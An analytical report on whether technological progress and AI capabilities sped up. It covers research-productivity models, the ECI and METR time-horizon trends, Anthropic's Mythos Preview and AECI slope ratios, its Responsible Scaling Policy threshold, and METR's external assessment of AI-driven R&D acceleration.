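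Assuming that *λ* is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate a *β* of 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the productivity of the whole American economy. So of the technologies they study, progress gets harder most slowly in chips. Progress per researcher still fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, because research on chips grew so quickly that it used up the easier improvements sooner.

These estimates of *β* have the same weakness as Wright's exponents. For chips, the calculation divides the steady growth of research by the steady growth of the technology, and any two steady trends would give some value. Companies also do more research on products that sell well, so progress can cause research as well as result from it. The evidence that *β* is above zero is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value.

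### A burst that fades

If research effort suddenly becomes *m* times as large and then keeps growing at its old rate *n*, the growth rate of *A* immediately rises to *m*^*λ* times its old value. But faster progress makes further gains harder to find more quickly, so the growth rate gradually falls back to *λn*/*β*. By then, *R*^*λ*/*A*^*β* has returned to its old value. Since *R*^*λ* is *m*^*λ* times as large as it would have been, *A*^*β* must be too, so the technology ends up *m*^(*λ*/*β*) times as good as it would have been.

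With the estimates for chips, doubling research effort once would eventually multiply chip density by 2^(1/0.2), or 32. The same change in the whole economy would raise productivity by only about 23%. Measured in years of past progress, the two gains are much more alike. The log of the gain is (*λ*/*β*) ln *m*, and the old growth rate is *λn*/*β*, so the lead is

(ln *m*)/*n* years

*λ* and *β* cancel out, so a single doubling of research puts a technology ahead by the number of years research normally takes to double. That is about 10 years for chips and 16 for the American economy.

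The table uses the figures for chips to compare two changes. In the first, research effort doubles once. In the second, its growth rate doubles permanently, from 6.8% to 13.6% a year.

| Years after the change | Research doubled once: growth compared with old rate | Lead in years | Research growth doubled: growth compared with old rate | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
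| 5 | 1.55 | 3.7 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 5.9 | 1.59 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 8.2 | 1.88 | 10.7 |
| 30 | 1.07 | 9.2 | 1.97 | 20.1 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 10.2 | 2.00 | keeps growing |

The single doubling stays ahead of faster growth in research for about 16 years. Over the first decade, progress averages about 1.6 times the old rate, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a lasting bend.

The second change takes effect slowly for the same mathematical reason as the bend under Wright's law. Multiplying both sides of the research equation by *βA*^*β* gives

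rate of change of *A*^*β* = *αβR*^*λ*

Each year's research therefore adds to *A*^*β* in proportion to *R*^*λ*. If we ignore its starting value, *A* is proportional to accumulated research raised to the power 1/*β*. This is Wright's law with research in place of production. In both cases, one year of extra effort is small compared with all the effort before it.

### What makes a bend last

A new tool that makes every researcher twice as productive would also cause only a temporary bend. It doubles *α*, which has the same effect as doubling *R*^*λ* once, because the two are multiplied together. Growth would stay faster only if tools kept improving. If *α* grows at a steady rate *h*, the long-run growth rate of the technology becomes (*λn* + *h*)/*β*.

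The growth rate can also change permanently if the exponents change. If *β* fell by half, the technology would eventually grow twice as fast without faster growth in research. A higher *b* in Wright's law has a similar effect, because each doubling of production cuts costs by more. A new technology that replaces an old one, as electric light replaced gas, can have different exponents and more room for improvement.

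Otherwise, a lasting speedup needs production or research to keep growing faster, and that is hard to sustain. Spending on AI training cannot triple every year for long. The share of people who work in research cannot rise forever either, so research by people must eventually grow no faster than the population, unless each person becomes more productive. (AI that does its own research could remove this limit.)

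Temporary bends can last a long time. According to Jones, growth in the United States has been well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because people became better educated and a growing share of the world's resources went into research. Those increases cannot continue indefinitely, but a forecaster looking only at those 50 years of data would have little reason to expect slower growth.

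## Did AI capabilities begin to improve faster in 2024?

AI models probably did begin to improve faster in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. The change came at about the same time as the first *reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. It is less clear whether improvement also sped up in other kinds of work, and whether the faster pace will last.

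To tell whether AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, researchers need one scale that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark rarely works for long, because leading models soon answer nearly all of its questions correctly.

### Two scales of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

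score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 0.1, a model scores 73% when its ability is ten points above the difficulty, 88% at twenty points, 95% at thirty, and 98% at forty. Two strong models can therefore differ in ability but get similar scores on an easy benchmark.

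A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the actual results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale, because other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

The equation contains only the difference between *C* and *D*, so the zero and unit of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. That doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, but the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the ratio between two slopes. Steady progress on the ECI is a straight line on a linear scale, not a logarithmic one.

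METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of success. A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, not the time the model spends working, which may be only minutes.

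The calculation resembles the one for the ECI, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

chance of success = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

The variable *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers can also calculate horizons for 80% success. These are shorter, but *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that they still grow exponentially.

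Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In their conversion, a gain equal to roughly 4.5 ECI points doubles the horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon in hours.

### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI fitted a line with one breakpoint to the best ECI scores and found that they rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR's time horizon also began to grow 40% faster, but later, in October 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the horizon's doubling time as about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

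These results roughly agree. At four and a half ECI points per doubling, the horizon would double every 6.7 months at 8 points a year and every 3.6 months at 15. The measured doubling time was close to this at the old pace, at 6.9 months, but it fell only to 4.4 months, so the horizon sped up less than the ECI.

Part of the contrast on the ECI comes from a slow year just before the break. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and by early April 2024 the record was only 1.5 points higher. If the old rate of 8 points a year had continued from April 2024, the record would have reached 140 by November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, 14 points higher, which equals 21 months of progress at the old rate. Projecting the old rate from GPT-4's score in March 2023 instead reduces the lead to about seven points, or ten months.

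GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 115 to 133. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates. The slope before 2024 will still be hard to estimate precisely, because few models from that period set records.

### Eight curves tested on unseen data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a speedup differently, by comparing how well eight curves predict data that were not used to fit them. The study covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

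In the formulas below, *y* is the score and *t* is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Steady |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a bend or both |
| Line with a possible corner | One line, or two that meet | Steady, or a bend without a jump |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Speeds up very gradually |
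| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Slope rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Slope keeps rising, at a pace set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Slope itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Reaches infinity at *t*₀ |

The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record and used it to predict the later part. They then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. They judged the curves mainly by the size of their prediction errors over the next six months.

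They also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score each day, one holding it constant between records and the other drawing straight lines between them. Daily tracking prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Finally, they removed single models or blocks of data to see whether a different curve would fit best.

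Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speedup, whichever way the researchers prepared the data. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so the study found both a one-time jump and faster growth. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures. The evidence for a speedup is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was sudden, and curves that fit the past about equally well give very different forecasts.

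The reasoning split also had an advantage that testing on unseen data cannot remove. The researchers fitted each curve without the later scores, but by April 2026 they knew that reasoning models had done well, which could have influenced their decision to include a curve that separates those models from the others.

The ECI scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 137.4 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, or about 5.5 points a year. The best reasoning model's score rose from 136.4 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro fourteen months later, or about 15 points a year, which is 2.7 times as fast. When o1-mini appeared, it scored about two points above the non-reasoning trend line, a jump equal to five months of growth at the slower rate. The faster growth then widened that gap by about two more points in roughly three months.

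This could help explain why the ECI seems to bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. A fit that forces two lines to meet treats a jump as part of the bend, so it places the bend too early. The two rough lines here cross in June 2024. The two-month gap between April and June is well within the uncertainty, though something else may also have changed that spring.

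### What could have caused it

Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers were using more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They were also letting models do more computation for each answer. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these two changes because most reasoning models combine them.

Using more computation per answer can easily produce a jump in capabilities, since a model that can check its work makes fewer mistakes. It can sustain a faster rate of improvement only if developers keep increasing the computation, which makes each answer cost more unless computing gets cheaper. Reinforcement learning can keep improving capabilities if developers keep scaling it up and adding new tasks.

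WeirdML offers some evidence that reinforcement learning caused the faster improvement seen on other benchmarks. A single straight line fitted WeirdML's results best, which suggests steady progress with no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setting. If models had begun improving faster in general, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too. But the WeirdML record includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily go undetected.

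AI progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Before 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning might produce such a jump and bring models to an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but it did not.

The faster pace may be temporary if it comes from scaling up a method that initially used little computing power. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computing power used for training and grows 20-fold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share would grow fivefold each year, reaching 5% after one year and 25% after two. It would use all the computing power for training before the end of the third year, and from then on could grow only as fast as the total. The gains already made would remain, but this source of extra growth would end.

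Nobody has shown such a slowdown yet. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

That estimate has a wide interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the old pace. An estimate this uncertain cannot show whether growth was slowing, steady or speeding up again. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI may show a further speedup from October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

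### Ability has no natural unit

AI ability has no unit like those for a ship's speed, which don't depend on which ships people build. A one-point gain on the ECI represents the same improvement near the top of the scale as near the bottom only because the method assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. A different curve could rank the models in almost the same order but stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, which could create or remove a bend in the trend.

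How fast the time horizon appears to grow also depends on the scale. The rise from five hours to twelve is a little over one doubling on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale it is larger than all earlier progress combined. Neither scale is the correct one for measuring ability in general.

A change of scale cannot explain the whole difference between reasoning models and other models, because it would not change their ranking. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 146.8, while GPT-4.1, released two days earlier, scored 137.4, and o3 would still be ahead if the scale were stretched. A change of scale could remove the difference in slope, though, because most leading reasoning models score higher than nearly all non-reasoning models. If a point above 137 represents less real progress than a point below it, the two groups may have improved equally fast.

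The time a task takes people is an outside reference for its difficulty, but difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with that time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between the two, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

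This unevenness probably doesn't explain the speedup from October 2024. Ho and colleagues' conversion gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and o1-mini a horizon of about 30 minutes, so leading models had passed through the easy range before October 2024. Correcting for the unevenness would lower the growth rate before that date and make the later speedup larger.

### How independent is the evidence?

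The three measures that sped up at the same time overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The ECI and the mathematics index both include results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics. People also design new benchmarks to be difficult for current models, so a change in how they design them could affect several measures at once.

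METR's time horizon provides a partial check because it uses human completion times instead of estimated benchmark difficulties. Those times are also uncertain, because METR usually averages the successful attempts and estimates the time when nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty and found that it changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but an error that changes every model's horizon by about the same percentage has little effect on the doubling time. One untested possibility is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If so, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

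### Tasks that are hard to check

The clearest gains are in work that a computer can check. A program passes its tests or fails them, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without asking a person to judge each one. There is no similarly quick test of whether a research question is good. The speedup may therefore be real but limited to tasks that can be checked automatically.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with figures on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extending the ECI trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

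The gap is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can give an AI. It is weaker evidence about whether progress sped up in 2024, because models can be far worse at messy work and still have started to improve at it faster. Four months of data from 2026 cannot show whether improvement on messy work sped up in 2024.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That rules out a stall in those areas but not a return to the old seven-month doubling, which would also be exponential.

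Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Two ratings a year apart show improvement, but it takes at least three to show a change of pace. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

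## Did Anthropic's progress jump or speed up in 2025 and 2026?

Anthropic's progress probably both jumped and sped up. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. Scores from later models, some of them unreleased, suggest that growth has also been faster since around October 2025. Estimates of the new growth rate range from barely above the old rate to almost three times as fast, and most of the best evidence is not public.

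### Five months above the line

Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic explains that it uses Epoch AI's statistical method but with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic published the AECI scores only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart.

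Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. A comment under *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes the relevant figures from the Opus 4.7 system card. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it. Dividing these gaps by the slope puts Mythos Preview 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead, which is within the margin of error.

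One explanation is that Mythos Preview is a bigger model. Leaked information described it as the first of a new tier, larger than the Opus models. A larger model usually scores higher, but a company gets that gain only once unless it keeps making its models larger. The blogger Mowshowitz takes this view in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, because Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the earlier trend line. If so, the gap between the two models comes from the extra size, and Anthropic's underlying rate of progress had not changed.

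Others saw the possible start of a faster trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from the chart that the best score rose by seven or eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that used to take about six months. Opus 4.7's score does not rule out a faster trend, because the model came out too soon after Mythos Preview to have benefited much from it, and a smaller model's score is weak evidence of how fast the largest models are improving. The analysis still concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

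A one-month error in a model's date also changes its lead by a month. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may have announced Mythos Preview unusually early in its development because it did not plan to release the model publicly. Mowshowitz instead thinks that Anthropic evaluated it after a longer delay than other models.

Mythos Preview looked less exceptional when compared with other companies' models. *How good is Mythos?*, which uses only public data, finds it a month or two ahead of the trend on many good benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test. On cybersecurity, it was at most a few weeks ahead and essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

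### What the slope ratio measures

Anthropic looks for changes in the pace of progress by calculating the slope ratio for the models that set a new AECI record. For Mythos Preview, it placed the breakpoint at each of the three previous models in turn and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

A jump would also produce a wide range of ratios, depending on the breakpoint. If a model is five months ahead of the trend and the breakpoint is *w* months before the model, a line drawn from the breakpoint to the model makes progress look 1 + 5/*w* times as fast as the trend, so a closer breakpoint gives a higher ratio. The table compares this formula, using the more exact lead of 5.1 months, with two of the published ratios.

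| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Published slope ratio | Ratio from a jump alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

A one-time jump matches the published ratios only roughly, partly because the two system cards give different slopes for the old trend. But it explains them about as well as a change in the growth rate does. The ratio of 4.3 in particular depends almost entirely on two uncertain scores.

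The slope ratio counts only models that set a record, so Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview, has no effect on it. Counting only records makes sense for tracking the best model, but here it excludes the data point that best supports a jump.

Anthropic acknowledged several of these problems. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had large error bars, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score. The company concluded that the trend in its models' scores had become steeper, but it did not know whether later models would continue at the new rate.

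*Over eight months of progress in two* puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 87 hours and considers what would happen if the horizon then doubled every month instead of every three. After seven months it would exceed 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If the old pace returned, it would reach only about 440 hours in the same time. The author did not consider monthly doubling likely. METR's later estimate for the year as a whole is much closer to the bottom of Anthropic's range than to the top.

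### The twofold threshold

The slope ratio matters to Anthropic partly because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing that research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

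A measured ratio above two is not enough to show that progress sped up, because a jump can also produce one for a few months. A jump equal to five months of progress doubles the apparent rate over a five-month window, even if growth before and after it is unchanged.

In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress. The people who made the main advances behind Mythos Preview said in interviews that AI had not helped them significantly. Any help would also have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed to the work that produced it. Staff reported that the new model made them about four times as productive, but they still needed computing power to test their ideas, so progress would speed up by less than a factor of two. Finally, when Anthropic checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research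 contributions, it found them smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind.

The interviews are the most direct of the four pieces of evidence and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the advances secret. If people did make those advances unaided, that is evidence against a lasting increase in the growth rate, because one good idea raises the level once and faster growth requires good ideas to keep arriving at a faster rate.

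By August, the company was less confident. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but that its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate of slightly less than a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

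In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it.

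### METR's assessment

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of the question so far. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to EconoTimes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and accepted free use of the company's models but no payment. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, computing power and staffing. Anthropic could refuse requests for information and remove anything non-public from the published version.

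METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

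METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. The AECI is the main evidence it could publish. At a slope ratio of 1.9, a year of growth puts the models about 11 months (0.9 × 12) ahead of the old trend.

| AECI estimate for the year from October 2025 | Slope ratio | Lead over the old trend after one year |
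|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 11 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 6 to 22 months |
| Range across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1 to 23 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 5 months |

The Mythos Preview jump could account for part of the central estimate. If record-setting models arrived evenly over the year and the growth rate never changed, but a five-month jump happened halfway through, fitting a new line that starts from the old trend in October 2025 would give a slope ratio of about 1.5. A jump alone is therefore hard to reconcile with the central estimate, but it is roughly at the lower end of METR's interval.

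In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz argues that a jump alone no longer fits when the unreleased models are added, and the estimated slope ratio rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval, so the argument depends more on where the newest points lie than on the ratio. It also requires consistent dates. If an analyst dates older models by their release and unreleased ones by when they were first tested, the newest points appear too early on the graph by the usual delay before release. A three-month delay would look like three extra months of progress. Outsiders also cannot check the unreleased models' scores by testing them.

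A jump plus a smaller speed-up fits the estimates well. If growth rose to about 1.6 times the old rate in October 2025 and Mythos Preview added a separate five-month jump, Anthropic would have been about 12 months ahead of its old trend a year later. If growth instead rose to 1.9 times the old rate and stayed there, with no jump, Anthropic would have been 11 months ahead. One year of data cannot distinguish these two explanations.

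### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised growth to about 1.7 times the old rate. If growth across all developers is 1.4 times the old rate, the same share would mean AI alone raised it to only about 1.3 times.

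The cause of the speedup may have changed during the year. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, which agrees with Anthropic's statement that people made the advances behind Mythos Preview. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Human discoveries may have started a temporary speedup, and AI may then have kept growth from slowing again, but only if AI tools kept improving.

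Reports from Anthropic's staff are consistent with AI playing a growing role. In informal polls, staff typically estimated in the spring that AI multiplied their productivity by about four, and some estimates in October were as high as twelve. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered quickly. The spring poll was voluntary, offered a fixed set of answers and included an example that could have influenced the 130 people who responded.

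Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much AI speeds up progress, because progress does not rise in proportion to productivity. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited in *Over eight months of progress in two*, thinks a fourfold gain already speeds up progress by about 1.75 times. Cotra thinks doubling the pace might now take a tenfold gain.

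If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply a power of 0.19, Cotra's 0.30 and Greenblatt's 0.40. A twelvefold productivity gain would then speed up progress by factors of 1.6, 2.1 and 2.7. All three are large enough for AI to explain much of METR's estimate, but only if the twelvefold figure is right. According to METR, AI systems had also not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

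### Did Anthropic catch up with OpenAI?

The blogger nostalgebraist instead suggests that in late 2025 Anthropic had the one-time speedup that OpenAI had already had in 2024. If so, an analysis of Anthropic alone would show a new speedup, even though AI as a whole had sped up earlier. Epoch AI dates the field's speedup to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

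Data that Kaplan published in December 2026 give this account some support. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's curves for both companies fall over time, but he argues that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn during reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the examples below. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

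| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 |

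OpenAI's best score rose by 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 points a year, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's rose by 10 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, or about 15 points a year. Values read off Anthropic's chart suggest that its models reached o3's score of 149 around November 2025, about seven months after OpenAI did. Anthropic was therefore still behind OpenAI, with room to catch up, when its own trend seems to have bent.

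Catching up could also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

This explanation has weaknesses. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored seven points higher than its predecessor from four months earlier. If reinforcement learning caused the speedup, the speedup should have started well before October 2025, unless Anthropic expanded that training much later. One company catching up also would not by itself speed up progress in the field's best models, yet the estimate for all developers is still above one. The extra growth from catching up ends once a company has caught up, so the explanation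 becomes less plausible the longer Anthropic's faster growth continues.

Revenue growth also seems to support an acceleration, but with a similar complication. Combined revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company grew faster than before. Similarly, the average price of light fell faster when people switched to a source that was already improving faster.

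### What later models could show

The accounts' forecasts diverge over time. The table shows how far ahead of its old trend Anthropic would be under each account, assuming that any bend began in October 2025.

| Account | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-month jump only | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Growth at 1.9 times the old rate until October 2026, then the old rate | 11 months | 11 months | 11 months |
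| Five-month jump plus lasting growth at 1.6 times the old rate | 12 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| Lasting growth at 1.9 times the old rate | 11 months | 16 months | 22 months |

If the 1.9-fold bend lasted, the best model in April 2027 would be about six AECI points above where it would be if the faster growth had ended in October 2026. That difference is as large as the original Mythos Preview gap. Telling the 1.9-fold bend apart from a jump plus a 1.6-fold bend would take much longer, because even in October 2027 their forecasts differ by only two months of progress.

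Comparing models of similar size would help more. If size caused the jump, Mythos models should improve at the old rate, along a line above the one for Opus models. If growth has sped up generally, both lines should get steeper. In June 2026, Anthropic said the next Mythos model, Mythos 5, was on the expected trendline in its ability to automate AI research. That is hard to interpret without knowing whether the company expected the old slope or a steeper one.

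Showing that AI caused a lasting speedup requires evidence about the research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform and how companies divide their computing power. If AI is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as AI does more of the work, after adjusting for changes in computing power. Cotra considers a case in which that acceleration compounds, which would soon put Anthropic ahead of every forecast in the table. But if companies agree to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged, a flatter trend in 2027 would no longer show that the speedup was temporary.

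## Has growth in the whole economy changed pace before?

The largest changes in economic history were changes in growth rate. After farming spread, and again after industry did, the world economy kept doubling far more often than before, rather than jumping to a higher level and then growing at its old pace. Economists disagree about whether these were two separate increases in the growth rate or parts of one long acceleration, and records of the ancient world are too poor to settle the question.

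Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly estimates of population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected population figures going back a million years. They imply these doubling times:

| Period | Time for world population to double |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 233,000 years |
| 300,000–25,000 BC | 158,000 years |
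| 25,000–10,000 BC | 22,000 years |
| 10,000–4000 BC | 7,400 years |
| 4000 BC–AD 1 | 870 years |
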